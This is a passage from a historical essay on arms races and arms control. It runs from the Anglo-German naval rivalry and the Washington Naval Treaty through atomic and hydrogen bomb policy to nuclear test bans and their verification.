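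Other powerful Germans disagreed. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg would have traded battleships for better relations with Britain. A treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept higher naval spending. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became the largest party in the Reichstag that year, and Tirpitz worried that Churchill's speeches would help them. But the Kaiser consistently sided with Tirpitz.

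British motives were mixed too. Churchill admitted to colleagues in 1914 that he expected no agreement. He needed Liberal votes for his naval budget, and a German refusal would help him get them. The Conservatives called an agreement unworkable, and Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought it dangerous to negotiate with "so unscrupulous an adversary". In the spring of 1914 Churchill had a chance to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta. According to Maurer, the agenda Churchill drew up included limits on ship size and mutual inspections to reduce spying. The foreign secretary and the prime minister stopped the trip.

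By then the race had eased without a treaty. From 1912 Germany put more of its money into its army to face France and Russia on land, and in 1913 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that he could accept a British margin of about 60 per cent. But the easing was fragile, and in the spring of 1914 the Kaiser was again pressing for more ships, although Tirpitz had concluded that they would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Tirpitz himself wanted another 150 to 200 million marks to make the existing fleet readier for a sudden attack, and Bethmann Hollweg fended him off.

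Anyone who predicted in 1912 that Germany would refuse a limit was therefore right. But the race slowed anyway, because Germany had a more urgent use for the money. The slowdown didn't prevent war. The foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) points out that Britain had to fight Germany even though it had won the battleship competition.

### The offer in Washington

After the war the German fleet was gone, but the United States, Britain and Japan had large shipbuilding plans. President Warren Harding invited them, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks on 12 November 1921 by proposing to scrap a large part of the world's battle fleets. According to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), his audience included prime ministers, admirals, all of Congress and about four hundred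 journalists.

Hughes believed in a kind of inevitability. "One program inevitably leads to another," he said, in the text printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He thought this was a reason to stop at once, because if the ships then under construction went ahead, rivals would build others to match them, and an agreement that only slowed the race would leave its cause in place.

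He proposed to stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 of them, totaling 1,878,043 tons, according to an Associated Press report in The Tampa Times. The American share was about 846,000 tons, or 45 per cent. It included fifteen new ships, some over 80 per cent complete, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000.

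The money already spent is good evidence that the United States had wanted these ships. It is less certain that it still wanted them, since Congress might have refused to pay for the rest of the programme. But neither Britain nor Japan could safely plan on Congress refusing.

The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), sets these ceilings:

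| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start building one until November 1931. After the treaty took effect, they had six months to make the first group of condemned ships unable to fight, by removing such things as guns and ammunition, and another year to finish scrapping them.

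Some of the exceptions came from a quarrel over the Mutsu, a new Japanese battleship paid for partly by public donations. Hughes had listed it for scrapping, but Japan insisted on keeping it and gave up the older Settsu instead. To restore the balance, the United States was allowed to finish two more battleships and Britain to build two new ones, provided that they scrapped six older ships between them. This bargaining suggests that the governments still valued battleships.

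Japan's lower ceiling was harder to settle. Its navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, thought that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan should prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. But the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, recognised that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States when the talks began, but that its economy was only 18 per cent as large. Japan could not have expected to hold a ratio of 60 per cent in an open race.

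In return, Japan also got an American commitment not to build new bases or strengthen old ones in the Philippines, Guam and most other American islands in the Pacific, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several island chains. Singapore lay just outside the area where the rule bound Britain.

The limits on bases mattered because a battle fleet needs fuel, docks and repairs. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific without a strong base at the far end would arrive weaker than when it left. If it lost two-fifths of its strength on the way, it would meet the Japanese fleet on equal terms. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, treats the limits on ships and bases as a joint attempt to favour defence in the Pacific. Japan could feel fairly safe at home with a fleet too small to threaten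 California much.

### What had changed since 1912

Money was tighter, for one thing. Britain and Germany had complained about the cost of dreadnoughts but kept paying for them. By 1921 governments had war debts and ruined economies, and Hughes said that limits which had once been desirable were "now a matter of vital necessity". In Japan, moderates feared that a race would heavily burden the economy.

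Public opinion had also changed. In 1909 British crowds had demanded more ships, and in 1913 almost all German newspapers had disapproved of Churchill's offer. Hughes was speaking to people who had just lived through the war. Harding opened the conference the day after an unknown American soldier was buried at Arlington on Armistice Day, and he dwelt on the burial in his speech.

The governments of 1921 also had different political aims from Germany's. Germany had seen its fleet as a way to win British neutrality and a higher standing in the world. In 1921 Britain was willing to accept equality with the United States, and Japan's leaders would tolerate third place for a while. The powers were settling related disputes at the same time. In December 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and France agreed to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific, and Britain agreed to end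 its alliance with Japan.

Hughes also made a better offer than Churchill had. Churchill asked Germany to stop building while it was behind, whereas Hughes offered to stop when the United States had a huge programme under way and the strongest economy to finish it. The eventual bargain also gave Japan the limits on bases. Both men made their proposals in public and bypassed the usual diplomacy, so publicity alone can't explain why only Hughes succeeded.

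These causes are hard to separate because they all changed together. Political aims probably mattered most, since the Kaiser had refused an offer that would have saved him money without worsening his relative position. But it took a world war and the fall of the German monarchy to change those aims, which is a reasonable argument for pessimism.

### Counting ships without inspectors

The naval treaty had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that their absence made the treaty possible. Spying was enough to check compliance because capital ships were very large and took years to build. The Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship "from one source or another". American officials also thought capital ships were easy to count and hard to hide. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty was confident that they would catch a large one.

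Coe and Vaynman overstate slightly when they say that the naval treaties made no provision for cooperative monitoring. The Washington treaty required each government to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and what the ship's displacement and main dimensions were. Foreign attachés and spies could then check these declarations. Hughes had wanted to go further and ban the making of guns, engines and hull parts before a ship was authorised, which would have outlawed the kind of stockpiling that frightened Britain in 1909.

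Aircraft were much harder to limit. Hughes left them out of his plan because navies could easily adapt some types of commercial aeroplane. Factories that made passenger planes could also switch to bombers in a war. Armies raised a similar problem, since conscription let a government expand its forces quickly with men who had civilian jobs. British officials noted that France could draft as many skilled mechanics into its air force as it liked, without paying to train them in peacetime.

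Limits on air and land forces would therefore have needed inspectors. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both the British and the French thought the supervision had worked. They were probably too confident, because Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union during the 1920s. The French thought any wider agreement would need similar inspections.

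Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed its military weakness. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth. Saddam Hussein also worried about what inspectors would reveal, though to his enemies rather than to a friend. The Americans had the more ordinary fear that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

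This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because better inspections might not have saved the wider talks. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, Germany demanded equal rights in arms while France wanted to keep its superiority. Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference the next year. Inspectors could have counted Germany's soldiers and aircraft, but they couldn't have resolved the dispute over how many it should be allowed.

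### Where the race went next

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit total cruiser tonnage. Hughes had proposed limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. He had also proposed ceilings for submarines. The conference dropped all these limits, and France declared when it ratified the treaty that the battleship ratios did not apply to other kinds of ship.

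Navies that could not start new battleships turned to cruisers, and many built them up to the size limit. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, but in the London treaty of 1930 they and Japan accepted limits on their totals of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in replacing capital ships to the end of 1936. Competition had shifted to cruisers within a few years, but negotiators took eight years to limit it. Cruisers were far smaller and cheaper than battleships, however, so building them probably did not use up all the money saved on battleships.

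The treaty was meant to limit battleships, the strongest ships of 1922, but it also gave navies a reason to develop the aircraft carriers that would replace them. It allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each, well above the 80,000 Hughes had suggested. The U.S. Navy notes that the powers had nearly filled their battleship allowances while their carrier allowances were mostly empty. The treaty also let each power convert into carriers two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States built the Lexington and the Saratoga this way, and Japan built the Akagi and the Kaga, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

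*The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that both Germany and Japan cheated on their commitments. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but it accepted naval limits in a separate agreement with Britain in 1935. It then declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built it about a fifth heavier. The Admiralty had assured ministers in 1932 that it would readily detect a large excess, but it failed to detect this one before the war. Spies could count ships much more reliably than they could estimate their weight. The extra weight made a single ship more dangerous but did not give Germany a fleet that could challenge Britain's.

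The treaty required a power that wanted to leave at the end of 1936 to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, by which time officers who shared Katō Kanji's views had won control of the navy. Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in London in 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, still restricted the size and guns of individual ships but dropped the old ratios. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, which was almost twice the old tonnage limit and took four years to complete. The notice period and the long construction time gave Japan's rivals some time to respond.

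The general pause in building battleships lasted about fifteen years. It continued through changes of government in all five countries, the start of the Depression and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, though they kept arming in other ways. Some of that saving would have come anyway, because the Depression cut budgets. Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Battleships in 1922 were an exception, because naval experts then measured a whole fleet's strength by its battleships.

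Critics answer that the treaty weakened the countries that kept it. Guam and the Philippines were poorly defended when Japan attacked them in 1941, and Britain had lost shipyards and skilled workers by the time it needed to rearm. These weaknesses were real, but the treaty was only partly to blame. For years the United States built fewer cruisers and carriers than it was allowed, and Congress might not have paid for big Pacific bases anyway. Without a treaty, Japan would also have been free to build from 1922. The critics have a stronger argument about timing. Japan largely accepted the limits while moderates ran its navy and withdrew once they had lost control, so the limits lapsed just when the other powers most needed them.

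## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

The atomic bomb was much harder for spies to track than battleships, which took years to build in the open, because the early research looked like ordinary university physics. By 1939 physicists in several countries knew that uranium atoms could split, and that this might make an enormously powerful explosive. Germany had some of the best of these physicists. According to HistoryNet, it had also begun its uranium research two years before the United States, and it quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a reactor, after Allied raids damaged it. Refugees from Hitler, among them Leo Szilard in America and Otto Frisch in Britain, urged their new countries to get the bomb first.

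### A race with one runner

The fear peaked in the middle of 1942. On 22 June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German work, and assumed that German scientists had seen the same possibilities as his own scientists and drawn the same conclusion.

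The Germans had seen the possibilities, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. German scientists continued modest reactor research while the Americans moved on to production.

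The Germans made this decision because of cost and timing, not out of restraint. But it still counts against the claim that competition always drives rivals to build, because Germany was at war, had the scientists and badly wanted new weapons, yet decided against this one.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wanted every contrary hint explained away before he would disregard the danger. As with Iraq sixty years later, a lack of evidence did not reassure people who were already worried.

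Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 the team found a trove of German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

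By then the project no longer depended on the threat from Germany. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of the race to some of them in the past tense. American planners were now thinking about Japan, and some about the Soviet Union.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project to deter Hitler. According to his *Rotblat Account*, he heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of men a day fighting Germany. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He appears to have been the only scientist who left for this reason.

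Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues. He gathered from other conversations that many of those who had also feared a German bomb stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. But he thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

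The Bulletin grants that the scientists were right to call for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew, but argues that the sprint also brought the Soviet bomb closer by giving Soviet spies secrets to steal. After Hiroshima, Stalin sped up his own programme and Britain restarted the one it had paused. The mistake about Germany therefore helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

### Owning the atom in common

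In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might cause an arms race with the Soviet Union. They suggested sharing the science and letting an international body carry out inspections.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what the United States should propose. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's technical advisers. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the committee's report, which appeared that March, the most detailed American plan of the period.

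The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspections would not be enough. Any country with its own plants for making reactor fuel would be close to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it intended. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel that the report wrongly claimed could be treated to make it useless for weapons. This plan would have made verification much simpler, because any national plant for making bomb material would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

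The plan also dealt with breakout by spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs. The world would then be back in an arms race, but no country would start it far ahead. However, the United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage, and the plan set no date for the country to stop making them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but reduced its role, leaving most mining and refining to private companies. He also made two changes that were harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

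One of Baruch's conditions was that no country could veto the punishment of violators, which was to be swift and certain and might include atomic attack. He cared a great deal about this, but it probably mattered little. As Acheson and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the rest would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules.

The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and gave up nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

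The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have to disarm first and trust Stalin not to build his own.

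In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Whether a better offer would have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Clearer thinking in Washington, or a less stubborn negotiator than Baruch, would probably not have saved the talks.

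Many American officials did not want a deal because the United States was sending most of its soldiers home and they thought only the bomb could hold back a Soviet invasion of Europe. They were also more confident of winning an arms race than resigned to one. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

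The Soviet side was at least as unpromising. Stalin fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The transparency–security trade-off was again part of the reason, since a survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would have given American bombers a list of targets.

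Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb project, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin refused because he expected Truman to refuse, the two men may have been in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and a convincing American offer might have made some difference. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, they were in deadlock. His apparent lack of worry about an arms race suggests deadlock, though historians have far fewer documents from his side than from Truman's.

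Zaidi and Dafoe list some circumstances in which control might have been possible, but most are remote, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union accepting a junior place in the world. Another is rough parity between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any sequence of steps toward control would have left one side exposed along the way.

Believing that conflict was unavoidable, several American generals and columnists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. A listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing in a speech that war between the superpowers was bound to come, and that America should strike while it alone had atomic weapons. But the American public did not want another war, and the armed forces had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea which targets to bomb. The superpower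 war that Russell expected has not happened.

### The argument over the super

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum and much sooner than Groves had thought possible. American officials now had to decide whether to develop a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, which releases much more energy. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, asked whether to develop a hydrogen bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

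The commission had already put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. In a report dated 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, and none of the members present disagreed. The committee still supported other weapons work, and in the same report it called for faster development of atomic weapons for the battlefield and for studies of how to make more bomb material.

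The committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a super within five years. But no calculation or laboratory experiment could show that a design worked, so the builders would need at least one test explosion, and perhaps several. This made their work harder, but it helped the case for a ban, because such an explosion would be very hard to hide.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the super. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide", because its size suited it to killing whole populations. They answered the objection that the Russians might build one anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying. They added that if the Russians used a super, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs.

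The committee's own figures allow a rough check on that last point. A super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy. So 20 to 100 atomic bombs could devastate as much ground as one super. The United States had somewhat more than 100 atomic bombs in 1949, equal on this measure to only a handful of supers. But few cities were big enough to need a super, and the stockpile was growing fast.

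The other two signatories, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their advice depended more on what the Soviets did. They proposed that Truman invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because existing instruments could probably detect a test, and the United States could use its atomic bombs to punish a violation. Fermi later testified that one should try to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A ban at that stage avoided the worst difficulty of 1946, since neither side had a super that it would have to give up first.

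The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "super", for years. In October 1945 he had written to Fermi, "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." He thought people could only delay it. Advocates of a crash programme feared a Soviet lead. By 1949 they could also point out that Washington had just badly misjudged Soviet science, and that a pledge not to build the bomb would constrain the United States more than Stalin.

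Truman gave the question to Acheson, now secretary of state; Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission; and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. They met on 31 January 1950 and discussed whether Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a start. Time's *The Atom* records that Acheson and Johnson voted to proceed at full speed and Lilienthal voted against. Truman announced that afternoon that work would continue. Nobody had asked the Soviet government whether it would join the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

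### The standstill of 1952

The American design of 1949 turned out not to work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam soon found a better one, and the government prepared to test it in November 1952. In April of that year the State Department set up a disarmament panel, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Bush, which advised against the test.

Bush suggested offering the Soviets a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. A blog post by johnw, *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, explains that Bush thought this would avoid the problem of the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, because explosions that large would reveal any violation. In terms of the repeated game, the other side would detect cheating in the first round that mattered. Research could continue in secret, but a government that never tested its bomb could not be sure that it would work.

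The Truman administration went ahead anyway. The main tests on each side were as follows.

| Date | Country | Device |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", a full thermonuclear device of about 80 tons, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Sakharov's "layer cake", about 400 kilotons, whose power its designers could not increase indefinitely |
| March 1954 | United States | First hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could drop |
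| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Hydrogen bomb of potentially unlimited power |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) argues that the Soviets needed three years to match Mike. Writers have often put the gap at only nine or ten months by counting to the Soviet test of August 1953, but the article argues that the device tested then was really a large atomic bomb boosted by some fusion.

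### Was it a missed chance?

American restraint would not have kept the Soviet Union from starting work on a hydrogen bomb, because Soviet work had already begun. In 1945 Soviet intelligence was asking Niels Bohr about superbombs, and Fuchs probably passed on the early American design that year. In June 1948 the Soviet government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several students to the problem, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. One of the students was Andrei Sakharov, who soon thought of the layer-cake design. All this happened before the General Advisory Committee met. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, there is no evidence that Stalin or his scientists ever hesitated.

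Sakharov later became the most famous critic of Soviet weapons policy and had every reason to wish that restraint had been possible. Yet he wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin. In his view, Stalin would have seen an American suspension as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have continued either way. Sakharov was only 28 when Truman made his decision and had no part in Stalin's policy, so this is an informed guess. But it fits the other evidence historians have about Stalin, and it is strong evidence against the hope in the majority's annex that America could limit war by setting an example.

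It is weaker evidence against a test ban. Bush's proposal did not depend on Stalin's good will, since the United States could watch for a Soviet test while continuing its own research. The risk depended on how much a Soviet head start would have hurt. York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought that the United States could have waited without upsetting the balance of power, and that the Soviets would probably have taken longer to build a true super if they had not learned from the Mike test that there was a better way. The Americans also had a good substitute. In November 1952 they tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the layer cake.

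Washington's actions may also have affected the speed of the Soviet programme. Within weeks of Truman's announcement the Soviet government set a schedule for building and testing the layer cake, and in March 1950 it moved Sakharov to a secret weapons city to work on it. The Soviets might have done this anyway after their successful atomic test in 1949. On the evidence, Teller was probably right that the weapon could be delayed but not prevented.

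A standstill might not have lasted long. Stalin died in March 1953, but his successors tested the layer cake that August and celebrated it. If the ban had covered that device, it would have collapsed about nine months after the Americans would have cancelled Mike. A ban on only much larger explosions might have held until late 1955, when the new Soviet leaders had been in power for more than two years. We don't know how they would have responded, because the United States never made the offer.

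## Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958

By 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That March a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests after years of failed talks. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that his hopes had dimmed but that he would keep trying. He said he was haunted by the thought that if the talks failed "there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and "15 or 20" by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations.

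Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine countries that have nuclear weapons today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and most historians think Israel, which has never admitted having nuclear weapons, built its first a few years later. That makes six nuclear powers in 1970, compared with the ten Kennedy had feared. India's first test, in 1974, brought the number to seven at most by 1975, when he had feared there would be at least fifteen.

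Kennedy's forecast applied only if the talks failed, so he was not claiming that the outcome was inevitable. The talks then partly succeeded. Such a warning is hard to judge as a prediction, since it may turn out wrong because people acted on it.

Some officials were more willing to accept that nuclear weapons would spread. After China's test, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wondered whether the United States should oppose every new nuclear power, since it might want India or Japan to be able to answer a Chinese threat with their own bombs. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study the problem. In January 1965 it advised him to try much harder to stop the spread.

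### The pause of 1958–61

Vannevar Bush suggested a ban on hydrogen bomb tests in 1952, but the Truman administration ignored him. By 1958 fallout from tests had alarmed people all over the world, and diplomats were taking a ban seriously. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on 31 October, and by early November all three had stopped testing. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and each held back while the others did. France, which was outside the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

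The pause in testing lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. That October it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric ones the following spring.

Although detection was almost immediate, the Americans were still at a disadvantage, because a big series of tests takes months to prepare and the Soviets had prepared theirs while the talks went on. This was a form of breakout, though not quite cheating, since nobody had promised not to prepare and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. Kennedy said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He partly relented in June 1963, when he promised not to test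 in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't.

### Three inspections or seven

Tests in the atmosphere are hard to hide because radioactive debris drifts across borders. But in 1962 Kennedy explained that instruments could detect an underground explosion in the Soviet Union but not tell it apart from one of the country's three or four hundred earthquakes a year, so someone would have to inspect the site.

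The Soviets had long treated on-site inspections as a cover for spying, another instance of the transparency–security trade-off. By early 1963 they had accepted inspections in principle but disagreed with the Americans over the number. Moscow offered up to three a year, while Washington, which had once asked for twenty, wanted seven. Khrushchev believed, or claimed to believe, that an American negotiator had already said about three would be enough. The Americans denied it. The two sides had also not settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would be on the teams, so a compromise of five inspections would not have resolved the dispute.

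A simple calculation shows how much the number mattered. Suppose that a government secretly carries out five tests in a year, and that seismologists are left with N tremors, including those five, that might be explosions. Inspectors pick k of them at random and recognise any test they visit. Their chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − 5, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

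| Suspicious tremors in the year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Real inspectors would not choose tremors at random, and even a 10 per cent chance of exposure might deter some governments. But with 350 suspicious tremors, neither side's number of inspections, three or seven, would have done much. Better seismology was more useful than four extra inspections, since three inspections among 20 suspicious tremors would be far more likely to expose a test than seven among 350.

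In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on the rest of the ban in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no provision for inspectors. On 1 August, before the signing, Kennedy said that the United States would go on testing underground, according to Realtime1960s (1963). By 12 September, when Kennedy was pressing the Senate to approve the treaty, more than 90 governments had signed it.

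The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union have never openly broken this ban. It ended most of the fallout, though France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the improvement of weapons. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, points out that all the nuclear powers continued to test underground to develop new bombs. Competition moved to whatever the treaty allowed, much as navies had turned from battleships to cruisers.

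### Listening for explosions

Seismologists gradually learned to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, which they could not do in 1963. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while in an earthquake masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. With more stations and better instruments, scientists could compare the two types of wave and rule out most earthquakes.

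The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiators in Geneva then drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. The Geneva conference needed consensus to adopt the treaty and could not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

The treaty's monitoring network detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation in Vienna that runs it, said in February that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified. The network can identify explosions anywhere in the world down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*,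 an interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. Floyd notes in *Less testing was a choice* that the network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, including the smallest.

The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and lacks nine of those ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, though it finished building its 32 monitoring facilities that year and still sends their data to Vienna.

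Countries have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the treaty bound them. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the half-century before 1996, or about 40 a year, and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and September 2017. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the world passed its previous record for the longest time without a test. The big powers arguably gave up little, because they already had the results of hundreds of tests and could replace new ones with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. The pause is therefore a weaker example of restraint than a ban in 1958 would have been, though some American officials now want to end it.

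### The quarrel over very small tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* notes that Vladimir Putin had announced a test of a nuclear-powered underwater drone the day before, but such a test does not involve a nuclear explosion. A week later Putin told his officials to prepare for tests.

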